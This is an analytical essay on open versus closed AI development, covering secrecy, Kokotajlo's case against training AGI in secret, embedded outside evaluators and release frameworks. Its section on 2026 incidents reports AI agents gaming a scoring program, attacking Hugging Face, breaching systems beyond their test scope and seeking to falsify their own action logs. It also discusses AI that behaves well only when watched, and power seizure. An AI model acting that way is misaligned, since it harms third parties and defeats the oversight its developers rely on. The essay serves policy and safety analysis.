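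An earlier case supports her second point. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, which Mythos Preview had discovered. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the next day, ITWeb reports. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the findings affected no system in use, which made publication an easy choice. Publication also saved people from adopting a scheme with a hidden weakness. Outside cryptographers can't examine the withheld December findings in the same way, so they can't tell whether the weaknesses are worse than the companies believe or whether there is a cheaper repair than replacing everything.

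Even if a method of breaking encryption stays secret until everyone has switched to new standards, those standards won't protect messages copied before the switch. Intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is the usual example of a great scientific secret. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders to keep the project funded, but nearly all other members of Congress knew nothing about it. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

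The Soviet Union knew far more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, independently passed on information about the bomb. Dividing the work into compartments had kept the project's secrets from people who had no wish to betray them and little ability to use them, but it didn't stop Fuchs, who needed to understand the whole design to do his job.

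In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded from this that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Aaronson reasoned in a similar way in November 2026 when he inferred what the laboratories must have from what they could do.

Even so, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the stolen design, so for most of that time Soviet scientists had the central idea but were short of uranium and of the reactors and factories needed to turn it into plutonium. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway (1994) estimated that they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have added two or three years to the four-year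 lead that the United States already had because of industry.

The same story provides one good piece of evidence for secrecy. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Soon afterwards, a German measurement wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the American result might have corrected this error, though historians disagree about how much it mattered, since Germany had other reasons for its choice and never gave its project comparable resources.

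A thief who steals AI training methods still needs chips, much as a country with stolen bomb designs still needs uranium, and export controls on chips may delay the thief for longer than secrecy does. Stealing a model's weights would be more like stealing a finished bomb, whereas Fuchs could take only information out of Los Alamos. The thief would have a working model and could copy it at will, provided it had the hardware to run the copies.

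The United States also made poor use of its four years, at least for defence, which shows that the third premise can fail even when the second holds. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and nobody has yet built a reliable defence against nuclear weapons.

### How many months secrecy buys

A secret ends when the first of the four ways out succeeds, so the average wait is shorter than the wait for any one of them. If the four are independent, and each is equally likely to happen in any month, the average time until the first is:

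1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the average waits for theft, an insider leak, distillation and rediscovery. Nobody has measured them, so suppose for illustration that they are 48, 36, 12 and 9 months.

| What the developer prevents | Average time until the secret is out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 months |
| Theft | 4.5 months |
| Distillation, by keeping the model off the market | 6.3 months |
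| Everything except rediscovery | 9 months |

With these numbers, a perfect defence against theft would keep the secret for less than two extra weeks, because it usually gets out some other way first. If theft were the quickest way out, as it might be for a model that a foreign government badly wants, the same defence would add much more time. The calculation also treats all four ways out as equally bad, even though theft by one government gives the secret to only one other party, while posting weights on a public forum gives it to everyone.

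The time outsiders need to match the gain from a secret training technique can be roughly estimated. If the technique makes training *F* times more efficient, and outsiders keep doubling their own efficiency every eight months, as the field did from 2012 to 2023, they will match the gain after 8 × log₂ *F* months, even if they never find the same technique. A twofold advantage would last eight months, and a fourfold advantage would last sixteen. Moonshot claimed a 2.5-fold improvement for Kimi K3, which would have lasted about eleven months as an advantage if Moonshot had kept it secret and nobody else already had it.

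However, that historical rate comes from years when most laboratories published. If they all stopped publishing, each would have to make more discoveries alone, and secrets would probably last longer. AI researchers have the opposite effect. If they doubled the pace of discovery outside the company, the eleven months would shrink to between five and six.

Defenders can't use all of the time that secrecy provides, because they can't start preparing until somebody tells them about the discovery. If the cryptographic discoveries date from July 2026, the public heard nothing for about five months, and OpenAI and Anthropic will finish moving their own systems up to a year after the discovery. Companies with fewer engineers will take longer. An earlier warning would have given defenders more time, but it would also have alerted adversaries sooner that there was something to find.

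## Mistakes and power inside a closed project

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, argues in the organization's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would shut out the scientists and citizens who might correct an AI project's mistakes, while a determined foreign government would find out anyway. He expects a secret AI project to go much as the Manhattan Project did, which hid the bomb from almost all of Congress but not from Stalin.

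### The case against training powerful AI in secret

By AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, Kokotajlo means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. His argument runs:

1. A company will use its strongest system internally for months before the public learns what it can do.
2. During those months, a few dozen people will have the job of finding out whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group will decide what to do about their findings.
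3. The people who decide will have strong reasons to believe that it is safe.
4. So they will probably end up trusting a system that isn't.
5. If the system does turn out to be safe, the same few people will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

On the first premise, Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that developers usually announced a leading capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the delay to grow because company leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown, and because fewer staff would need to know the secret once AI did much of the research. Events in 2026 support him. The public learned of an internal OpenAI prototype because it was the main model behind that July's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype.

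The small group's decisions would go well beyond engineering. Kokotajlo's examples include whether the AI should help the company's lawyers and publicists defeat its critics, whether it should ever lie for the greater good, and which side it should take if the government and the company fall out.

He expects the company's leaders to bring in the White House, whatever their motives. A president who first learns of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who is already helping to protect it from spies is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. That president will also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak. The cryptography talks of 2026 partly fit this prediction, since the public heard nothing about them for months.

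The third premise is that people who have approved a risky project would rather believe that the risk was small. Engineers might propose redesigning the system so that people can read its thoughts. The redesign would take time and money and produce a weaker AI, and it might not work. A manager in a hurry can always answer that the AI probably isn't thinking anything terrible. The AI may also behave well only because it knows that people are watching.

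Kokotajlo gets from there to a catastrophe by distinguishing failures that an AI tries to hide or protect from failures that it doesn't. Developers can usually fix a fault that the AI does nothing to conceal, much as SpaceX's engineers study each exploded rocket and try again. A single fault that a highly capable AI actively protects might leave them no second attempt. Kokotajlo thinks hurried development will produce at least a few of these protected faults, and the fourth step depends heavily on that judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scoring program.

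The last step assumes that all the technical work goes well. The leaders could then instruct their AI to help them take over the American government. They might also give in to smaller temptations. For example, if they had made reckless decisions, they might fear a trial once they gave up power and ask the AI how to avoid one.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would cause an intense race, which somebody careless or power-hungry would win. He also thought the best protection against a tyrant was for good people to build AGI first. He now believes that much of the race is happening anyway, that rivals will go nearly as fast as they can whatever a leader announces, and that even good people would be tempted in the chaos he expects. He says he isn't confident about any of this.

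The claim about rivals is only partly convincing. A competitor that can't buy more chips or hire more researchers can still shorten its safety tests when it learns it is behind, as in the race model.

Kokotajlo doesn't want developers to publish the weights. He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study them, while terrorists still can't get a copy. His proposals include:

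- Chief executives would declare that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once a company's internal models reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important test of capability.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was using internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that its work does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission.

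He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for problems. If, to take invented numbers, each group of reviewers had an independent 10% chance of finding a well-hidden flaw, three groups would find it 27% of the time and 30 groups would find it 96% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the groups shared blind spots, and it could disappear if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

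Giving 10,000 researchers access to the model also carries a risk that publishing the safety case doesn't. A foreign developer would need to recruit or impersonate only a few of them to begin distilling a model it couldn't buy. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate this problem because China's government will probably know what is going on anyway. That is a good reason to publish test scores and safety arguments, but a less convincing one for giving access to the model, because being able to query a model is much more useful than knowing it exists.

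### Is rule by one company a lesser evil?

When Alexander criticised OpenAI's founders on Slate Star Codex in 2015, he considered whether a big corporation might secretly build an AI stronger than the American government, but the prospect didn't worry him much. If Google took over the world, he wrote, its co-founder Larry Page might rule no worse than many politicians, especially with a superintelligent adviser and enough wealth for everyone. He still preferred constitutional government, but he thought this danger was far less serious than the probable destruction of humanity.

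Whether his conclusion follows depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose a closed project has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 20% chance of ending in lasting rule by a small group, and a more open project would change these to 12% and 5%. Openness would then raise the risk of extinction by two percentage points and lower the risk of lasting rule by 15. The open project would be the better choice for anyone who thinks such rule is at least 13% as bad as extinction (2 ÷ 15). Alexander would probably put the figure far lower, while somebody who expects a cruel dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow might put it higher.

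Kokotajlo rejects the trade-off between dictatorship and extinction because he thinks secrecy makes both more likely. He also challenges Alexander's reassurance that a government would step in once a company became, say, a quarter as powerful as the government itself. If the president has been part of the project from the start, the government, which is the most obvious check on the company, is already its partner.

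One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects that telling the public wouldn't spread power either. Whoever chooses the AI's goals would hold the power, and by default that is the company's leadership. If they inform the president, he can take over the choice. If they try to let everyone decide, the government may take control of the process, or the results may be nearly random because nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes transparency will lead to democratic control, but Kokotajlo claims less than that. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, but hopes that more people would inform those decisions and that a secret seizure of power would become harder.

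### Three sets of accidents in 2026

The systems Kokotajlo fears don't exist yet, but closed developers had many accidents with weaker ones in 2026. We can ask whether openness would have made a difference in each accident.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it the week before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Until METR reported in late August, people had believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly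 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Publishing the prototype's weights or training methods would not have prevented this, because any developer, open or closed, has to test a model before deciding whether to release it. More candour about earlier trouble might have helped, though. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's later account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If outside researchers had known in May, they might have pressed the company to separate its agents properly before July.

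The public heard about the attack fairly quickly because the victim had its own security team. A failure that stays inside the developer's network has no outside victim to notice it, and these failures matter most to Kokotajlo's argument.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In an assessment published in September, the company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

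Open weights would not have helped here either, since publishing a model does not correct the settings of a test network. Faster sharing of bad news between companies might have helped. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face revelations sparked a wave of similar admissions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. If companies also shared their logs, each could check its own tests for mistakes that others had already made.

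In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The magazine *Information Age* reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

This incident is the clearest case for earlier disclosure and the weakest for open models. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it could have told the Australian government privately that week, without revealing any weights or methods. If it didn't know, a duty to report incidents would not have helped, but outsiders with access to its records might have noticed the breach sooner.

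These cases may be a small part of the total. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. Outsiders learned of these incidents because the companies had given METR access.

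### Withdrawing a model, and letting outsiders in

The best argument for closed development is that a developer can withdraw a model that misbehaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. After the attack, OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. It also tightened controls on its computers, which slowed research.

Withdrawing the model also limited what anyone could learn from it. The prototype accounted for roughly 95% of the activity, but the outside investigators couldn't question it or rerun the events with small changes. They had to work from records, and there were too many to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

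Defenders of closed projects say that outsiders can still check the work if the company invites them. In an early example, the July investigation, two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but received free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. OpenAI set the questions, which excluded its safeguards, the extent of the damage and its plans for fixing the problems. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the cuts contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where otherwise noted.

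METR also admitted that the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its findings. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent while future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete. Both points are fair. METR found out far more than the public would otherwise have known, but few people would accept similar terms from an airline for a crash investigation.

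More ambitious arrangements followed in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

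CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator examines a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has this level of access and reviews what the company says about chemical and biological weapons. At the middle level, an evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level, which adds access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on risks, incidents and company practices.

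OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four outside groups. ITPro lists their tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of trained models, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.

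Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give the fullest account of the terms for one of these groups. Those terms differ from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Whatever the agreed questions require |
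| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | No internal messaging system; OpenAI must approve staff for conversations or be told first |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Apollo, in two reports |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
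| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether they think them justified | How they affect the conclusions |
| What evaluators hear from staff | Staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Under the rule on staff conversations in the last row, an employee who thinks that management is ignoring a danger can tell Apollo, but OpenAI can keep the information out of the report by refusing to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other proof. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like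 access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, which helps, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

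Even so, access of this kind has already produced an unwelcome finding. In a separate review that ended in October, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to want a milder finding. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details might show others how to speed up their own AI development.

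These arrangements weaken the second and third premises of Kokotajlo's argument. Some of the people judging the system no longer work for the company, and they have less reason to believe that all is well. But there are still very few of them, far fewer than his 10,000. They can report a danger but can't make anyone stop.

They do much less about his fifth step. Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's models obey their developers. If the developers planned to seize power, a perfectly obedient model would pass. Outside assessors would also have to ask who can give orders to the most powerful internal models, what those people have used the models for, and whether anyone has trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person.

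### One project or several

A secret loyalty of that kind would be easier to hide if only one organisation had the expertise to find it. This is one reason the research group Forethought gives for being wary of a single national project. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the United States and its allies merged their efforts. Development can be closed without being merged, since several rival companies can each keep their weights private, as they do now. But a merged project would probably be the most closed arrangement.

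| What might change | Effect of merging | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | Less | Regulation might reduce it anyway, and competition can also reward safety |
| Racing between the United States and China | Unclear | Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by speeding up |
| Concentration of power | More | Good rules might limit it, if the project kept to them |
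| Security against theft | Unclear | One project could afford better protection, but thieves would try harder and perhaps sooner |

Forethought's reasoning about China implies that if pooling chips sped up American development, it could make the race less dangerous, because a country with a longer lead has more room to pause later. This works only if China doesn't merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy doesn't cancel the gain, and American leaders are willing to use the lead. Politicians who had justified a merger by the need to beat China might find a pause hard to defend.

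A merged project would concentrate power further. No competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project wouldn't need to sell its best models to stay in business, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist a coup. Its rules could include checks, such as a duty to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought doubts that these would last. With enormous power and no competitors forcing it to sell good products, the project could simply drop the rule.

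Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. It thinks regulation could control the worst of the racing between Western companies, and that the government could help several companies to protect their weights as well as one. It stresses how unsure it is, and warns that anyone very confident that a merger would be good shouldn't be. It lists several ways in which it might be wrong:

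- Perhaps only a single project can be made secure enough.
- Regulation may fail to restrain the race between companies.
- China may be unable to keep up, in which case merging would lengthen the American lead.
- Someone may design a single project whose checks really do hold.
- The danger of AI takeover, or of world-ending weapons spreading, may be large enough to outweigh the danger of tyranny.

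Different estimates of the risk from misaligned AI probably explain much of the disagreement over whether to have a single project. Forethought's researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who puts it at 50% and thinks racing causes most of that risk could accept the rest of their analysis and still want one project.

Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators supports the idea that competition can reward safety, since a single project would have had no rival to match. But OpenAI then delivered something weaker than he promised, so competition seems more likely to lead companies to promise safety measures than to make them keep those promises.

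In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) takes no side between one company and several. He notes that having very few has an advantage, because a company that refuses to build a harmful product achieves little if a competitor builds it instead. He is more worried about who owns the project. A project owned by the American state would exclude 95.8% of the world's population, even if every American had an equal share. He prefers companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy.

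Bostrom compares the state project with existing share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The state project would score about 0.96, while existing share ownership, though very unequal, scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. These figures are a better guide to who would get the profits than to who would control the AI. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and founders could hold them, so a handful of people might run a company that millions partly own.

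Some supporters of a merger say it is coming anyway, so it would be better to start early and design it well. Forethought answers three versions of this claim. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. Governments will get involved for national security reasons, but they can hire companies as contractors, as they do for weapons, without merging them. The most worrying possibility is that AI begins to improve itself and gives one company a permanent lead. To prevent that, governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. They would have to impose these rules before the leader became strong enough to ignore them.

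## Arrangements between open and closed

Most serious proposals mix open and closed development. They differ over what to open, who gets it, and when. For example, a rule that made a leading company sell rivals the weights of its weaker models would open part of its work and leave the rest closed.

### Which parts to open

Bostrom judged each aspect of AI development separately, and Krakovna (2016) built on his list of aspects in *Clopen AI*. (Mathematicians call a set "clopen" if it is both closed and open.) She divided a developer's information into strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the members of an ethics board, and technical information, such as papers, data and code.

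| What a developer could share | Bostrom | Krakovna |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | No separate view |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Probably good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Forecasts probably good |
| Papers and data | Good now, but may tighten the race later | Worth sharing, and less dangerous than code |
| Source code | Good now, but may tighten the race later | Share some of it |

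Bostrom's doubts about sharing science and code depend partly on whose interests count. If only people alive today matter, he thought faster progress was very valuable, because more of them would live to enjoy the benefits superintelligence could bring, such as much longer lives. If future generations matter equally, a small rise in the risk of extinction outweighs any gain in speed, so a closer race looks bad. People can therefore agree about the effects of openness and still disagree about whether they want it.

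Krakovna wanted developers to publish the objective function, the code that defines an AI's goal, and to withhold the optimisation code, which makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values without being able to build the system.

That division fits today's models badly. A language model is pre-trained only to predict the next piece of text, and its values come mostly from later training. The nearest equivalents to Krakovna's proposal are the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Readers can object to the aims in these documents but can't tell from them whether the training worked.

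Neither writer listed weights separately. Krakovna came close when she warned against releasing all the code needed to run an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and the AGI would be hard to shut down. Open weights now pose that problem, so newer proposals mostly concern who gets the weights.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who decides | On what test |
|---|---|---|---|
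| Vetted access | Use of a closed model, often with fewer restrictions | The developer, sometimes with a government | Whether the user is trustworthy |
| Staged release | The developer's service first, the weights later | The developer | Whether the earlier stages went well |
| Tiered rules | The weights, if the model is safe enough | The developer, ideally under outside standards | How much harm an altered copy could do |
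| Delayed release | The weights of older models | The developer, after independent tests | Whether the older model passes |

### Vetted access

*Beyond the binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests two ways to let researchers study a model that is too dangerous to publish. A verified-access programme would let approved researchers download the weights. It would work like dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give medical and genetic data only to researchers who meet their security standards. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, would let researchers work with the model without holding the weights.

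Giving researchers access through a sandbox is much safer than letting them download the weights, which can leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. A leak makes the model available to the whole world, so the harm could reach far more people than a leaked medical database, which harms those whose records it contains. A sandbox costs more to run and leaves the developer in control of what researchers may do, but it could support much of their work.

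A developer that vets users may approve somebody careless or dishonest, and this becomes more likely as it approves more people. That would be a serious problem if it approved the 10,000 outside researchers Kokotajlo wants. The developer may also turn away somebody who needs help, just as the closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face when it was investigating its break-in. Vetting takes time, so a hospital that applies after an attack has started is too late. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. If they enrol early, this would help defenders who weren't among Anthropic's first partners.

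### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop if something goes wrong. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered it more widely through its service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab has proposed a similar path, in which it would widen access only when the evidence supports doing so.

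The early stages of a staged release provide little evidence about the last one. While a model runs on the developer's service, the filters are working and users can't train the refusals away. A small trial will also probably miss rare malicious users. If one user in 100,000 would attempt serious harm, a trial with 1,000 users has a 99% chance of including none of them, and vetted partners are less likely than most people to try. Staged release therefore can't replace tests in which the developer attacks its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It mainly gives defenders some time with the model before attackers get it.

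OpenAI used another kind of staging in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. It released the weights at each stage, so it could see what people did with a model they could alter. But this works only if people can predict from the small model what the large one can do, which is least likely when a capability appears suddenly.

### Tiered rules

Tiered rules allow open weights for models below some level of risk and impose stricter conditions above it. Özcan and colleagues want government-backed AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Formal international standards would be better still, but the Centre for Future Generations says the process of setting them is too slow for AI.

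The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, is more detailed, and leaves most of the decision to the developer. It considers four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and whether anyone can watch over it there.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as the developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what a capable attacker could get the model to do after altering it.
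- **Societal resilience:** how well society could prevent the harm or recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three outpace the fourth. A model that is too dangerous this year could therefore be acceptable next year if defences improve. Each model falls into one of three zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one.

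Imagine a company that wants to publish the weights of a new model called Heron. Before training, the company removes the most dangerous biology from the data. After training, it strips out Heron's refusals and fine-tunes it for harmful tasks, then does the same to the best open-weight model already available. These are the invented results:

| Test | Heron with safeguards | Heron after tampering | Best existing open model after tampering |
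|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 5% | 21% | 20% |
| Breaking into simulated company networks | 15% | 60% | 42% |

The first column hardly matters, because the company can't make anyone keep the safeguards. In biology, the tampered Heron adds one point to what people can already get. If 20% is too low to help a novice make a weapon, biology is no reason to withhold the model.

Hacking is more worrying, because Heron adds 18 points. The company asks who could use this ability. Perhaps only a professional team could do the tampering, but that team could post the altered copy for ordinary criminals to download. The company also asks whether likely victims could cope. Suppose large firms could, but small hospitals need six months to fix the flaws that Heron finds, so the company puts Heron in the yellow zone, gives the hospitals' software suppliers access through its service, and keeps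 the weights private.

Six months later, most of the hospitals have fixed the flaws. The company has given Heron better tools in the meantime, so it repeats its tests. The result is still about 60%. The hospitals are now resilient enough for Heron to move to green, and the company publishes the weights. If the biology tests had shown that Heron could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, Heron would have been red. The company might then have retrained it with stricter filtering and started again.

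Suppose that after only two months a rival publishes a model that scores 61% at hacking. Heron's marginal risk falls to roughly zero, although the hospitals are no safer. Tse and colleagues also want developers to consider the total risk that builds up over many releases. But they leave each developer to weigh the two risks, and a developer that is losing customers to the rival will probably give more weight to the low marginal risk.

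The framework also sets no scores for moving a model from one zone to another, so two honest companies could classify Heron differently. Tse and colleagues accept this because developers differ in how much risk they tolerate. But Z.ai, which helped to write the framework, would be judging its own models under it. Outside judges may also have a stake in the result. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, fear that stricter scrutiny of open models would protect the largest companies from competition.

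Even a compulsory outside test can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to evaluate leading models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If developers submitted five models in a month when CAISI had staff to test two, three would reach the public without a finished test.

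The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control, which is a larger gap. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open weights make loss of control worse than closed development does, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. That position is defensible for present models, but waiting for evidence would be risky with a much more capable model, because the evidence might appear only after the model's release.

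### Delayed release

Another approach is to keep the newest models closed and publish older ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain. Leading American companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passed an independent risk evaluation.

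The proposal is mainly about competition with China. Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. The Manhattan Institute thinks American releases are too irregular for businesses to plan around.

Delaying a model's open release has a safety advantage because it gives people time to learn what the model can do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but acknowledges that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those of frontier models may be unfamiliar. Defenders could also use the closed version during the delay to repair their systems.

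The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would be both good enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish. The measured gaps between American and Chinese models support this. If the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the best American closed one, an American model held back for a year before release would be about nine months behind the Chinese model, and few people would choose it. To compete, American companies could wait only about three months, which is less time than a hospital may need to fix its software.

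The two conditions also conflict. A model that beats every open alternative at everything would give attackers a more capable model to download. The plan therefore works best if companies can make a model better at ordinary work without making it better at dangerous work. Filtering makes this plausible in biology, but the results from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that it is difficult in hacking. Independent testers will also face pressure to pass a model once customers expect it on a certain date.

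### Rules bind only some developers

All four arrangements are limited because they restrain only the developers subject to them. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's tests provided information about gpt-oss but did not stop people from downloading these other models.

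How much a partial rule achieves depends on who is ahead. In December 2026, a ban on American open weights would have kept the weights of Amazon's Ergo off the internet, but it would have prevented very little misuse, because anyone could still have downloaded Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Keeping the weights of the best American closed models private achieved more, since those models were about three months ahead of any model with public weights.

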